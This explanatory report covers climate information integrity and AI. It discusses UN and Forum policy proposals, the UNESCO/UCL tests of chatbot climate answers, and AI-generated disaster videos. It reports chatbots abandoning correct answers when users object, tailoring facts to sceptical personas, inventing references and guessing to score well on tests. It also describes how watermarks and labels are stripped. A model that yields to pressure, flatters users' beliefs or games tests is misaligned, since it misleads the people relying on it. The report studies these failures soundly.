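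Contested policy questions need a different method because they have no agreed correct answer. Testers could ask Larch about nuclear power once as a supporter and once as an opponent, and check whether it gives both the same facts about cost, waste and emissions. They could also check whether each side would recognise its own arguments in Larch's answers. The company can report the results, but it shouldn't add them to the error rate.

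After the test, the company tries to fix the problems it found. It adds better Swahili sources and has Larch direct people who ask about emergencies to the official warning service. It then tests Larch again with new questions, because good results on the old ones might only mean that the engineers had trained Larch on them.

Finally, an outside auditor confirms that the version tested was the one the public used, regrades a random sample of the answers and adds its own questions. The company publishes the threshold, the method, the results for each language, examples of errors and the auditor's opinion. It holds back some of the questions for the following year. The results no longer apply once the company releases a substantially new version of Larch, so a yearly assessment may be too infrequent for a product that changes every few months.

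### What states would put in their plans

A national AI strategy is a government's statement of how it intends to promote and regulate AI. Adding a sentence that says AI should support reliable information would meet the request but change nothing. A government could do more by, for example, buying chatbots for public services only from companies that publish an assessment, or paying for test questions in its own languages. In the Larch example, the governments of Kenya and Tanzania would have a strong reason to pay for questions in Swahili, since a foreign company might not consider them worth the expense.

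The main climate plan is the nationally determined contribution (NDC), in which each party to the Paris Agreement states its emissions target and how it intends to reach it. The European Union was the first party to include information integrity in its NDC, which it submitted in November 2025. The core of that plan is a target to cut net emissions by between 66.25 and 72.5 percent from 1990 levels by 2035. The EU was well placed to go first because it could build on the Digital Services Act and a code of practice on disinformation, both already in place. Its plan is therefore a weak test of whether including information integrity in an NDC works elsewhere.

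A country without such laws could start with the priority actions that the Global Initiative drew from the Belém Declaration. According to EnviroNews Nigeria, these include policy frameworks based on human rights, funding for research, and public access to reliable climate information. A government might make the commitment to public access specific by promising that by 2028 its weather service will publish every official warning in a format that AI systems can read and cite. Such a promise might fit better in a national adaptation plan, which covers how a country prepares for the effects of warming.

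Countries submit new NDCs every five years, and the next round is due in 2030. A government can revise its NDC sooner if the new version is more ambitious, but many will probably wait. Countries also report their progress every two years, using indicators they choose. If a government includes an information integrity action without an indicator, it may never have to report what the action achieved.

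The Initiative's own timetable is shorter. The UNFCCC's *Plan to Accelerate the Promotion of Information Integrity on Climate Change* aims for measurable progress by 2028, partly through broader international coalitions. The plan rates public opinion as only moderately ready. According to the plan, people widely recognise threats to information and to the climate as serious risks, but are less aware of how the two are connected.

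### The Forum's ten recommendations and what is new

Nine months before the Priorities, the Forum on Information and Democracy, a non-profit organisation that works on rules for online information, published ten recommendations on the same subject. They came from a working group of the Partnership for Information and Democracy, a coalition of states, which Armenia and Brazil chaired. Almost 100 policymakers, researchers and civil society experts from 30 countries took part, according to the Forum on Information and Democracy's *New Report*. The group recommended that governments and others:

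1. build information integrity into climate and environmental governance, including crisis response
2. regulate platforms more strongly, with transparency, risk assessments and "due prominence" for reliable information
3. reform digital advertising so that environmental disinformation earns less money
4. expose vested interests, counter greenwashing and regulate environmental claims
5. protect environmental journalists and defenders
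6. support free and financially secure media and good environmental journalism
7. improve science communication, data and digital access
8. teach people about the environment and the media
9. expand research and monitoring, with shared methods
10. build up institutions and coordinate internationally

Brazil co-chaired both efforts, and they overlap considerably. The request that states include information integrity in their climate plans applies the first recommendation. The advertising charter follows from the third. Armenia and Brazil had already named a charter on climate advertising as a priority in their foreword to the Partnership's report.

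The two texts differ most on AI. None of the ten recommendations mentions AI. The Partnership's report discusses it mainly as a tool for making deepfakes and targeting people with disinformation. The Forum handles AI's wider effects in a separate working group. The co-chairs of the Global Initiative also treat AI as a source people consult about the climate.

The Forum wants governments to hold platforms accountable, including through risk assessments, whereas the co-chairs ask AI companies to assess themselves. A willing company could start without waiting for a law, but the companies with the worst results have the least reason to volunteer.

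The request for an assessment has a partial precedent in the UN Global Principles, launched in 2024. Scoop's *Global Principles for Information Integrity address risks posed by advances in AI* reported that Guterres appealed at the launch to governments, technology companies, advertisers and the public relations industry. In the Principles, the United Nations proposed that AI companies publish the results of independent audits of their models. Such audits can examine bias or security flaws without testing a model's answers about the climate, but the Priorities specify climate as the subject of the assessment.

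The Priorities also ask more of business than the Belém Declaration does. The declaration's signatories urged the private sector to commit to information integrity in its business practices, according to the press release reprinted by the Presbyterian Church (U.S.A.). A company could satisfy that with a statement of support, whereas outsiders can check a published assessment and repeat its tests if they doubt the results.

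The clearest addition is the request that companies disclose their footprints. The co-chairs based it on the UN communications department's earlier criticism of missing data.

Some of the Forum's concerns are missing from the coverage of the Priorities, including media education, digital access and "due prominence". Due prominence is the principle that platforms should make reliable information easy to find. On a search page, this means placing official sources near the top. A chatbot usually gives one answer instead of a list, so the equivalent would be a rule about which sources it draws on and whether it shows them to the user.

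## How reliable climate answers from chatbots are

The co-chairs justify the first aim of the Priorities by quoting a general statement about text, "Producing fluent text is easier than producing factual text", from the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The Panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity, and its co-chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. Like the IPCC, it documents what scientists agree and disagree about without prescribing policy. The United Nations (2026) released the preliminary report on 1 July and expects the first comprehensive one in 2027.

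The sentence appears in the opening chapter, in a passage on why AI output can be false. The Panel explains that language models learn to turn one sentence into many related, fluent ones. This lets them write new text instead of copying, but the new text may not be true. Users then often treat confident wording as a sign of reliability. The Panel uses a medical example because one in four chatbot conversations reportedly concerns health or wellness. The passage gives reasons why climate answers might be wrong, but no error rate for any subject.

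### Why fluent answers can be wrong

Engineers first train a language model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous amount of text. To answer a question, the model computes a probability for every possible next word, picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats. Suppose it has written "Since 1993, the sea at this port has risen by about". The model will probably produce the right figure if that figure appeared hundreds of times in the training text. If it appeared once or never, the model may produce a wrong figure in a sentence that reads just as smoothly.

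Chatbots should make few errors on topics that thousands of texts explain in the same way, such as the greenhouse effect, and more on local or obscure ones. They can also become likely to repeat a myth if enough people have repeated it. Developers sometimes make errors more common by training chatbots to score well on tests that give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". On a question with three options, a guess earns a third of a point on average, so this training encourages chatbots to guess rather than admit ignorance.

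In a later stage of training, people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one, and engineers adjust the model to produce more answers like those chosen. This removes many errors, because people reject answers they know to be false. But people also tend to prefer polite replies that confirm what they believe, as Poosuwan (2026) explains in an article on the UNESCO report for the Thai news site ThaiPublica. If someone who thinks warming stopped in 1998 prefers the answer that says so, the adjusted model becomes slightly more likely to agree with the next person who thinks the same. Over many thousands of comparisons, this can make the model sycophantic.

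A company can also change its chatbot's answers on purpose. Scientific American's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* reported that Grok had begun presenting climate science findings alongside claims from people who play down the risks. A reporter who asked about the threat on several days got a different emphasis each time. In one reply, Grok called climate change a serious threat whose "immediacy depends on perspective, geography, and timeframe". This variation is a reason to distrust screenshots of single answers from either side.

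Many chatbots now search the web and copy passages from the pages they find into the model's input before it writes an answer. This helps with questions about events too recent for the training text to cover, such as a storm last week. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found 39 major errors in the first five months of a trial in which it asked chatbots about false claims circulating online. Some of the chatbots gave correct answers days later, often citing the charity's own articles. Calculating an error rate from the 39 errors would require the number of questions asked.

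Chatbots can also pick up errors when they search the web. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, found that chatbots drew on unreliable outlets and sometimes mistook Russian propaganda sites for the established publications they imitate, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). A link under an answer is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right.

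Chatbots can summarise even a good source inaccurately. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee analysed almost 5,000 chatbot summaries of scientific texts, according to the press release *Prominent chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings, study shows* (2025). Most of the models drew broader conclusions than the original texts, and in the worst case 73 percent of the conclusions were inaccurate. Asking the models for accuracy made the problem worse. A chatbot might, for example, turn a finding about one coral reef in one hot summer into a statement about coral reefs in general.

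### What UNESCO and University College London tested

The largest test of climate answers is *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, which UNESCO and University College London (UCL) presented in Antalya on 16 November 2026. UCL researchers led the study, but UNESCO contributed the report to the Global Initiative, so the findings are not an outside check on the Priorities. The researchers used nine climate and environmental datasets (Das, 2026, *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back*), two of which they built themselves (Kitson, 2026, *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged*).

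The headline figure of 33 models is a maximum, and some tests used far fewer. The table combines figures from Global Issues, Das and a Ukrainian account, InternetUA's *ШІ може поширювати неправдиву інформацію про зміну клімату* (2026).

| Task | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answer textbook-style climate questions | Up to 33 | 88 to 96 percent correct for the best models |
| Judge whether evidence supports or contradicts a claim | Up to 33 | 71 to 77 percent for the strongest |
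| Judge the effect of one climate policy | Up to 33 | Up to 94.5 percent |
| Judge how the effects of two policies combine | Up to 33 | 33.8 percent on average |
| Keep a correct answer when the user objects | 15 | Accuracy falls by 31 to 35 percentage points |
| Answer in 13 languages | 5 | 88.6 percent in English, 78.3 percent in Swahili |

The models did best at explaining established climate science. *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* (Heath, 2026) reports that climate scientists judged the models' longer explanations comparable to PhD-level work. *CLINB* (Huebscher, Mach and colleagues, 2025) tested models on open-ended climate questions that Google DeepMind built with climate scientists. It found similar knowledge in the best models, but also found that the models invented a substantial share of their references. A student could therefore get an excellent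 explanation of ocean acidification with a citation to a paper that doesn't exist.

*Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues, 2023) had already proposed grading climate answers separately for how well they present information and how sound that information is. Its scheme has eight dimensions and 30 kinds of fault. A single accuracy score would hide the difference between a clumsy answer that is right and a well-written one that is wrong, which is the kind the Panel's sentence is about.

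Three of the UNESCO figures soon appeared in *Big Tech "Selling Us Hope While Hiding The Harms From Us"*, a conference newsletter from the coalition Climate Action Against Disinformation (CAAD). The newsletter says that when users mildly disagreed, eight out of ten models "started serving up disinfo" and scored just 75 percent on whether new evidence supports the consensus. It also gives a score of 33.8 percent on how climate policies interact. All three numbers come from the UNESCO report, but the newsletter combines results from separate tests and misstates the first result.

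The researchers gave models a piece of evidence and asked whether it supported or contradicted a scientific claim. The 75 percent figure comes from this test, which did not involve users who disagree. Kitson gives it as the average for even the strongest systems, so the average for all the models must have been lower. Guessing would score 50 percent if there were two possible answers, or 33 percent if the models could also answer that the evidence was inconclusive.

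Judging whether a study supports a claim is harder than it looks. For example, a study that finds more rain in each hurricane as the climate warms does not show whether hurricanes become more frequent. A careless reader might still say that it supports the claim that they do, because it is about hurricanes and warming and reports a worsening. Professional labelers also disagree about some pairs of claims and studies, so a perfect score may be out of reach. It is hard to say how bad 75 percent is without knowing how climate scientists would score on the same questions.

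### A challenged answer and its score

In a sycophancy test, a tester might ask a chatbot what has caused most of the warming since 1950. The chatbot answers that human activity has, mainly through carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, and the grader marks this as correct. The tester then writes, "I don't think that's right." If the chatbot apologizes and suggests that natural cycles may be the main cause, the grader records that it abandoned a correct answer at the first objection.

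If Larch had repeated its original answer, the tester would have applied more pressure. In the UNESCO test, the researchers first simply disagreed, then claimed expertise, and then presented fabricated evidence, according to Global Issues. For example, a tester might claim to have taught climatology for 20 years and then describe a study that doesn't exist. The score is the difference between the share of correct answers before the first objection and the share after the last.

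All 15 models gave way on at least some questions, and some endorsed the statement that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. The "eight in ten" figure describes how soon they gave way. EconoTimes' *UNESCO Study Finds AI Models Near Chance on Combined Climate Policies* (2026) correctly reports that in about four out of five cases where a model eventually changed a correct answer, it did so after a single objection. CAAD misreported this as a share of models, and Kitson's account can be read the same way. This mistake understates how many models gave way, but it also makes the result look much worse by suggesting that a mild objection nearly always works.

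The following illustration uses invented numbers that fit the published ones.

| Point in the conversation | Correct answers to 100 questions | Lost at this point |
|---|---|---|
| Before any objection | 90 | |
| After simple disagreement | 64 | 26 |
| After the user claims expertise | 60 | 4 |
| After the user cites an invented study | 57 | 3 |

The chatbot starts with 90 correct answers and loses 33 of them over three rounds, which matches the reported fall in accuracy. It loses 26 of those 33, or 79 percent, at the first objection, which matches "eight in ten". But this mild objection overturns only 29 percent of the original 90, and more than 60 percent survive all three rounds. Heath's statement that every model "gave up on providing correct answers" is therefore too strong if it means that a model gave up all of its correct answers.

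A chatbot that abandons three in ten correct answers because someone writes "I don't think that's right" is still a poor guide to settled science, since the user has given no reason to change the answer. The weakness extends beyond climate questions. Researchers at Google DeepMind and UCL found that language models can be overconfident, then quickly lose confidence when given a convincing but false counterargument, according to Tom's Guide's *Google claims AI models are highly likely to lie when under pressure*.

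The test doesn't measure how a model responds when the user is right. A model that never changed an answer would get a perfect score for firmness but would be useless to someone who had spotted a real mistake. In the illustration, Larch gets ten of the 100 questions wrong at first. A fair assessment would also challenge those ten answers with correct objections and report how many Larch corrects. Developers who train only for firmness might make a model less likely to abandon correct answers but also less likely to fix wrong ones.

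Graders also have to distinguish giving in from being polite. A chatbot that replies "You're right that the sun affects the climate, but it can't explain the warming since 1950" agrees with a true point without abandoning the finding. An automatic grader that looks for phrases of agreement would count this reply as a failure. For some readers it may even be the best answer, because it addresses the reason for their doubt.

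### What 33.8 percent means

The lowest score is on questions about whether two climate policies together would achieve more than, less than or the same as the sum of their separate effects. The correct answers come from En-ROADS, a simulator that estimates how policies and technologies affect emissions, energy and future warming.

Suppose a coal tax alone would avoid 0.2 °C of warming by 2100, and a wind power subsidy alone would avoid 0.1 °C. If both together would avoid 0.25 °C, the correct answer is "less", because that is below the 0.3 °C sum. The two policies overlap by closing some of the same coal plants. Electric cars and a cleaner power grid can avoid more warming together than the sum of their separate effects, because each car avoids more emissions when its electricity is clean. The temperatures here are invented, but the questions require the same reasoning.

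Picking at random among three options would give the right answer a third of the time on average, or 33.3 percent. For the 656 questions Kitson reports, that is about 219 correct answers, while a score of 33.8 percent is about 222. The difference is far too small to count as skill, because random guessing would score between roughly 30 and 37 percent in 19 tests out of 20. Das gives 656 as the number of policy questions in the whole study, so there may have been fewer about pairs, which would make that range wider. The CAAD newsletter is right about this figure.

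Models can score at chance level without answering at random. A model that always replied "the same" would also score a third if the researchers had spread the correct answers evenly. Its consistent mistake would be to add up effects that overlap. Random guessing and a consistent mistake need different remedies, but an average over many models can't distinguish them. The average could also hide a few models that did well.

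By contrast, when asked how a single measure, such as a coal tax, would affect the global temperature in 2100, the best models reached 94.5 percent, according to InternetUA. Many texts explain that a coal tax lowers emissions, but few work through what happens when a country combines it with a particular subsidy. This pattern fits the account of next-word prediction above, though the study doesn't prove that this is the cause.

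Maria Perez-Ortiz, the report's senior author at UCL, distinguished between asking AI "what we know about climate change" and asking what to do about it. The test measures what models can work out unaided, and it treats one simulator's results as the truth. The practical danger for a ministry is limited, because its staff can run En-ROADS themselves or have an AI system operate it. The danger is greater for a citizen or a busy politician who asks a chatbot whether two policies are worth having together and gets a confident answer.

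### Differences between languages

Five of the models answered questions in 13 languages. Accuracy was 88.6 percent in English and about as high in Spanish, French and Portuguese. It fell to 83.6 percent in Hindi and Bengali, 81.4 percent in Urdu and 78.3 percent in Swahili. The share of wrong answers was nearly twice as high in Swahili (21.7 percent) as in English (11.4 percent).

According to Poosuwan, the report attributes this to the quality and quantity of training text in each language, since a model does not work out an answer once and then translate it. That explanation is probably too simple, because some knowledge must carry over from languages with more text. Swahili makes up a tiny share of the text on the web, and a model that learned each language in isolation would do far worse in it than models actually do. But the knowledge doesn't carry over completely, and a user in Dar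 es Salaam can't tell when it hasn't.

Leona Verdadero, the report's lead author at UNESCO, pointed out that many speakers of the weaker languages live in South Asia and East Africa, where people are especially vulnerable to the climate. The questions may not be the ones that matter most to them. A farmer is more likely to ask when to plant after a late rainy season than how the carbon cycle works. Training text about local conditions is even scarcer, so the reported gap may understate the difference in practice.

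The report calls on technology companies to invest in local datasets. Having the software translate questions into English and the answers back would be cheaper, but it would add translation errors and favour English-language sources on matters that a Kenyan or Bangladeshi agency knows better.

### Chatbots that adapt to the user

A chatbot that already has information about a user can give answers that match the user's views, even if the user has not objected to anything. Global Witness (2025), a non-profit that investigates environmental and human rights abuses, tested this by presenting chatbots with two user personas, one with conventional views and one that doubted vaccines and the official account of Covid-19. According to The Nerve, the sceptical persona received climate denial, and Grok gave the most extreme answers, referring to "globalist parasites" at the COP.

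The three chatbots in the test behaved differently. Radio Free (2025) reported that ChatGPT also passed on misleading claims, but added a warning when it recommended climate sceptics. Meta AI recommended similar sources to both personas, including climate activists and official bodies. A handful of scripted conversations can't show how often real users get such answers. But Meta AI's result does show that a company can offer a personal chatbot without giving doubters different facts, which is useful to know when a developer describes sycophancy as unavoidable.

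NewsGuard found a similar spread in how often chatbots repeat false news claims. In August 2025, the rate was 10 percent for Claude, 16.67 percent for Gemini, 40 percent for ChatGPT and 56.67 percent for Inflection's chatbot, according to The Decoder. These percentages are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests that each chatbot was given about 30 prompts. If so, Claude and Gemini differed by only two answers, which could be due to chance, but Inflection's 17 errors are too many to attribute to chance. The claims came from the news in general, so the ranking may not hold for climate questions.

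Some errors exaggerate climate impacts rather than favour denial. *AI sees Climate Change as Hotter than Human Experts* (Tamang, 2025) describes a study that compared models' judgments with statements about climate impacts in the IPCC's 2023 Synthesis Report. The models frequently overestimated the impacts, and more so when the researchers asked them to answer as a climate scientist. Such exaggeration may also do harm, since a reader who later learns that a chatbot overstated one risk has a reason to doubt its other claims.

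As the press described it, the UNESCO test pressed models to replace correct answers with false ones, such as the claim about carbon dioxide. A company that copied the method should also test pressure to exaggerate climate risks. Someone convinced that humanity will die out within ten years can push a chatbot toward agreement just as a denier can, and Tamang's findings suggest that some models would need less pushing to exaggerate than to deny.

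### Weighing harm against benefit

More than a billion people use conversational AI each week, according to the Panel. The co-chairs said more people are turning to it for climate information but gave no number, at least in the UN News story that Global Issues republished. In the Reuters Institute at Oxford's 2025 survey of 48 countries and territories, 7 percent of people used AI chatbots for news each week, as did 15 percent of those under 25. The share has probably grown since. Neither figure is specific to climate questions, and many people see AI answers at the top of a search page without choosing to use a chatbot.

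The case for harm rests mostly on tests in which researchers played the user, which show that chatbots can give way when challenged. How much misinformation this causes depends on how many people argue with a chatbot about the climate, and whether they come away more certain than before. Someone who already rejects the science may barely change his views when a chatbot agrees with him, though he can quote it to others. Someone who is unsure and says so is more worrying, because a single mild objection is often enough to make a chatbot give way.

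The Panel treats sycophancy as a serious risk in general and links it to several severe mental health incidents, including deaths. Although these cases don't concern the climate, they show that a chatbot's agreement can affect what people believe and do, which makes it harder to dismiss the climate results as something that happens only in experiments.

Experiments with real sceptics have had more hopeful results. In a 2024 study by Kaiping Chen and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, more than 3,000 people talked with GPT-3, an early language model, about climate change or the Black Lives Matter movement. Those who most doubted climate science liked the conversation least, but afterwards they had moved about 6 percent toward the supportive end of the scale. In the same year, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that a conversation with a later model reduced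 people's belief in a conspiracy theory of their choice by about 20 percent, an effect that lasted at least two months.

These results are compatible with the UNESCO findings because Costello and his colleagues instructed their model to argue against the belief, while an ordinary chatbot has no such instruction. The same technology can confirm a false belief or weaken it, depending largely on how the developer trains and instructs it. A chatbot built to argue people out of their opinions would raise the concerns about companies policing opinion, especially if it went beyond settled science.

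The benefit also depends on what people would otherwise consult. A chatbot that answers about nine in ten textbook questions correctly is probably more accurate than most acquaintances or a random social media post, and a pupil can ask it to explain the greenhouse effect again in simpler words. It is a worse source than the IPCC's summaries or a national weather service. Verdadero's advice to use AI as one source, and never as the primary one, is sensible for anyone who has other sources. It is less helpful to a Swahili speaker who has few alternatives in her own language and gets the least accurate answers from chatbots.

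Current evidence suggests that chatbots are useful for explaining established science to people who want to learn it, but unreliable when users push back and poor at working out without help how policies combine. There is much less evidence that chatbots harm public understanding overall than that some of their answers are wrong.

These results become outdated quickly. Press accounts of the UNESCO report don't name the 33 models, but the newest models of autumn 2026 are probably missing because testing, expert grading and publication take months. Companies have since updated or replaced the chatbots that NewsGuard and Global Witness tested in 2025, and the GPT-3 results are only of historical interest.

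Newer models may well do better on pairs of policies, because developers have worked hard on reasoning. Sycophancy is less certain to fade. It comes from rewarding answers that people like, and companies still want people to like their products. Reliability can also decline. Peters and Chin-Yee found that newer models summarised science less accurately than older ones. The search chatbot Perplexity rejected every false claim in NewsGuard's test in August 2024 and repeated almost half of them a year later.

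## AI-generated images and video during climate disasters

A fake flood video can reach hundreds of thousands of people, while a chatbot gives a wrong answer to one person at a time. At the launch of the Priorities, the co-chairs said that AI-generated images and videos "can spread faster than official warnings" during climate disasters. The UN News story that Global Issues republished contains no example or figure to support this.

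The warning matters only if fakes exist, many people see them, and they change what people do. There is overwhelming evidence that they exist, fairly good evidence that many people see them, and little evidence that they change behaviour.

Nobody seems to have published the data needed to test whether fakes spread faster than official warnings, which would be an hourly count of how many people in the danger zone had received the warning and how many had seen a fake. The nearest evidence is a 2018 study of Twitter by Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral, in which true stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. But the study compared news stories that users passed on to each other, whereas a government can send a warning to every phone in a district within seconds. At COP30, UNESCO's Guilherme Canela assumed that climate disinformation spreads faster and said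 that "we still know very little" about why, according to de Carvalho in *'A wave of truth': COP30 targets disinformation threat to climate action*.

### Belém, Hurricane Melissa and Nepal

Before COP30, a video circulated of a reporter standing knee-deep in floodwater in Belém, the host city. The reporter, the bystanders and the flood were all AI-generated, so there was no official flood warning for the clip to compete with. *COP disinformation hits record high* (oiiclimate, about late September 2025), a newsletter linked to the Brazilian Observatory for Information Integrity, reported that the clip reached 460,000 people. TerraDaily's *AI-generated disinformation tactics spotted ahead of COP30* (2025) reported that it was still on TikTok without an AI label on 6 November, four days before the conference opened, although researchers had flagged it. The clip drew angry comments about the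 conference and a politician, but nobody measured any other effect.

Hurricane Melissa is a better test, because fakes circulated while Jamaicans could still prepare. The storm struck on 28 October 2025 with winds of about 295 km/h, a few weeks after OpenAI released Sora 2, a model that generates video from text. The day before, the news agency AFP found dozens of fake videos, most with a Sora watermark, according to The Standard's *AI generated fakes proliferate as Hurricane Melissa nears Jamaica*. Some showed sharks or invented newscasts. Others showed locals partying or jet skiing, which was potentially more dangerous because it made the storm look harmless. TikTok appeared to remove more than two dozen of the videos after AFP flagged them.

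The warnings about Hurricane Melissa came before the fakes. Eurovision News Spotlight's *Deluge of AI-generated and old content masks true impact of Hurricane Melissa* points out that the storm was in the news well before it reached land, which gave people time to make fakes about it. The fakes competed with the warnings for attention, and once power cuts kept some Jamaicans from posting, they also took the place of real footage.

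On 26 August 2026, a flood and debris flow in Nepal killed at least 616 people. *How To Tell If A Disaster Video Is AI-Generated Or Fake* (Borkotoky, 2026) reports that the debris reached the valley floor at about 8:30 a.m. and that the first misattributed video was online by lunchtime. The fakes came too late to interfere with any warning, so any harm fell on the search and relief effort. *In disaster aftermath, Nepal battles a flood of misinformation* (Kathmandu Post, 2026) describes families looking for missing relatives amid recycled and generated clips.

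One of the Nepal fakes showed an aircraft bombing a dam, and a Facebook user captioned it "Before they say it's climate change". The US Geological Survey considers a glacial collapse the flood's likely trigger. Atkinson's *AI content masquerades as Nepal flood disaster coverage* used a reverse image search to show that the clip had been online since at least 10 May. Early copies carried an AI watermark, according to SBS's *Nepal-Tibet floods* (2026). VERA Files' *Water dam collapse did NOT cause Nepal-Tibet flood; clip is AI-GENERATED* (2026), a fact-check from the Philippines, debunked a similar clip two days after the flood, but fakes about the disaster were still spreading on 2 September.

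### How many people see them

Fact-checkers have recorded large audiences for individual AI-generated clips, but larger audiences for real footage from another place or time. The table gives reach for Belém and views for Melissa.

| Event | AI-generated clip | Real footage with a false description |
|---|---|---|
| Belém before COP30 | 460,000 | 1.9 million and 2 million |
| Hurricane Melissa | Almost 500,000 | 1.3 million and 1.8 million |

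The first Belém video in the right-hand column came from Tbilisi, Georgia, and the second was two years old. The video with 1.3 million views was a compilation of older storms, and it was TikTok's top result for Hurricane Melissa for part of the day the hurricane struck. Another compilation had 1.8 million views by the afternoon before landfall, according to PolitiFact's *These clips don't show Hurricane Melissa in Jamaica*. Some of the clips in that compilation came from Oklahoma, Italy and Mexico.

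Fact-checkers chose these examples, so they are not a random sample, and AI-generated clips do attract many views in total. Chan and Sobhan (2025), in *Phony AI videos of Hurricane Melissa flood social media*, counted millions of views for a group of videos that were partly AI-generated and partly spliced from old footage. But other evidence is consistent with the table. Borkotoky reports that most of the Nepal fabrications were not AI-generated, and Paula Dootson of the Queensland University of Technology told SBS that mislabelled content is the most common visual problem for response agencies.

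View counts are also a poor measure of how many people in danger saw a fake. Jamaica has fewer than three million inhabitants, so many of the 1.8 million views probably came from people abroad, who didn't need to evacuate even if they believed the sharks were real. Viewers abroad can still matter, because some are editors or donors. According to the Miami Herald, an AI-generated image of a wrecked Jamaican hospital got tens of thousands of shares and likes on X before a user-written correction appeared, and the New Zealand Herald published the image and later took it down.

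### Whether they change what people do

Many viewers believe the fakes. Under a Sora video of an old man who refused to leave his home for "a little breeze", one person prayed for his house and mango tree, and another asked him for updates. These comments are good evidence that the two viewers believed the video, but neither did anything dangerous as a result. Amy McGovern, a meteorologist at the University of Oklahoma, predicted in comments to AFP that such content will "eventually" lead to deaths. The OECD incident database entry *AI-Generated Videos Spread Misinformation During Hurricane Melissa in Jamaica* (2025) also describes the danger to the public only as potential.

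The evidence is better for rumours in general than for AI-generated images and video. *Extreme weather is creating a perfect storm of misinformation* (Bittle, 2026) describes a claim after the 2023 Maui fires that the US emergency agency, FEMA, would seize the homes of people who applied for aid, which gave survivors who believed it a reason not to apply. After Hurricane Helene in 2024, threats led FEMA to temporarily change how its teams worked in parts of North Carolina. False stories about the agency were circulating at the time, and neither these nor the Maui rumour depended on generated video.

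At least one apparently AI-generated image has disrupted a public service after a natural hazard, though not a climate disaster. In December 2025, after a small earthquake in northern England, a picture of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster spread online. Network Rail stopped trains while staff inspected the bridge, which was intact, and the BBC reported that 32 services were delayed. The railway's managers only had to think the picture might be real to stop the trains, and a rescue service that receives a fake video of people on a roof is in the same position.

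Researchers still do not know whether fake images and videos keep residents from evacuating. They could test this by showing volunteers a simulated news feed, adding fake videos of cheerful jet skiers for half of them, and asking everyone when they would leave. A survey after a real storm would be more realistic but harder to interpret, because people who already doubt the authorities may be more likely both to watch such videos and to stay home.

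### What the 267 percent figure measures

Journalists covering COP30 often cited a 267 percent rise in disinformation about the conference. The figure came from the Observatory for Information Integrity and the coalition CAAD, and was first published by the newspaper Folha de S.Paulo. The researchers searched for COP30 keywords that appeared with words such as "disaster", "joke", "catastrophe" and "failure". They found 14,000 such pairings, which they described as a 267 percent increase from July 2025.

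The method could include honest criticism and miss the best-known fake. "COP30 will be a failure unless rich countries pay" would presumably count as a pairing, although many climate campaigners share that opinion. The fake reporter's line, that this was the Belém "they want to hide from the world", contains none of the four published words.

The total would also rise simply because more people talk about a conference as it approaches. If the number of all posts about COP30 grew as fast as the number of pairings, the share of hostile posts didn't change.

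The dates and the arithmetic are unclear too. The newsletter gave the figure when 50 days remained until COP30, or around 21 September, so the count can't have covered all of September. An increase of 267 percent makes the later number 3.67 times the earlier one, so if the 14,000 pairings belong to the later period, the July figure was about 3,800. But the newsletter also says that climate disinformation had "doubled", which would be an increase of only 100 percent.

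The press described the pairings more definitely, as "examples" of disinformation. TerraDaily and DW's *Disinformation rife ahead of climate summit in Brazil* (2025) both reported more than 14,000 of them between July and September, and attributed them to CAAD's report *Deny, Deceive, Delay*, released on 6 November. Euronews (2025) gave the AI-generated Belém video as one of the examples. The researchers didn't sort the pairings by whether anyone had used AI, so the figure can't show whether AI caused the rise, although a reader could easily conclude that it did.

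A smaller count in the same newsletter comes closer to measuring disinformation. The researchers checked 100 posts about COP30 from the previous month against a reference guide and found lies or disinformation tactics in 30. The count doesn't show what share was AI-generated, and it applies to COP30 posts in general only if the 100 were a random sample.

### How marking and detection work, and how they fail

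A company that makes a video generator can mark its output with metadata, an invisible watermark or a visible label. Detection tools are for footage without a usable mark.

Provenance metadata is a record inside a file of which tool made it and when. Under the most widely used standard, C2PA, the software computes a short code from the file's contents and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature, and if someone alters the picture, the code no longer matches. Platforms often drop the record when they compress uploaded videos into new files, and a screen recording never contains it. The Washington Post uploaded a Sora video with this metadata to eight platforms in October 2025. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and it did so in a description they had to open.

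Signed records could also help with the more common problem of old footage presented as new, if cameras added them and platforms displayed the date. The records can't prove that a scene is genuine, since a camera will sign a recording of a screen playing a fake.

An invisible watermark is a pattern of tiny changes to the pixels that software can detect but people can't see. It can survive compression and moderate cropping, so it often outlasts the metadata. Google's watermark, SynthID, showed that a clip of Hurricane Melissa with almost half a million views and no label was AI-generated. At the time, only early testers could use the detector. By August 2026, OpenAI had a public tool that found SynthID watermarks in fake before-and-after pictures of a Nepali town, according to *Fact Check* (2026) by Lead Stories, a US fact-checking site.

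A watermark detector can identify only the watermarks it was built to find. Someone can use a generator that adds none, or run freely available model code with the watermarking switched off. Determined users can also damage a watermark by adding noise or passing the picture through another model. Failing to find a watermark is therefore hardly any evidence that a clip is real, although finding one is strong evidence that it's AI-generated.

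Visible labels need no special software, but they are easily lost when a post is copied. The maker of a clip of Hurricane Melissa's eye wrote in the caption on 26 October 2025 that it was "not real", but copies then circulated as genuine, according to Full Fact's *Video appearing to show Hurricane Melissa from above is AI*. Lead Stories found that in September 2026 people shared a similar clip, also first posted on 26 October 2025, as footage of Hurricane Polo. A video of a flooded San Francisco carried an AI label on TikTok, but an account on X presented it as real on 30 November 2026. Lead Stories debunked it the next day.

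Other people remove the labels on purpose. Chan and Sobhan note that third-party tools can easily erase Sora's logo, though they may leave a blur. Viewers also overlook labels that are still there, as the prayers under the Sora videos show. A missing label can also mislead. Dootson points out that synthetic clips may carry a label while footage of a past event doesn't, so users who have learned to look for labels may trust the old footage more.

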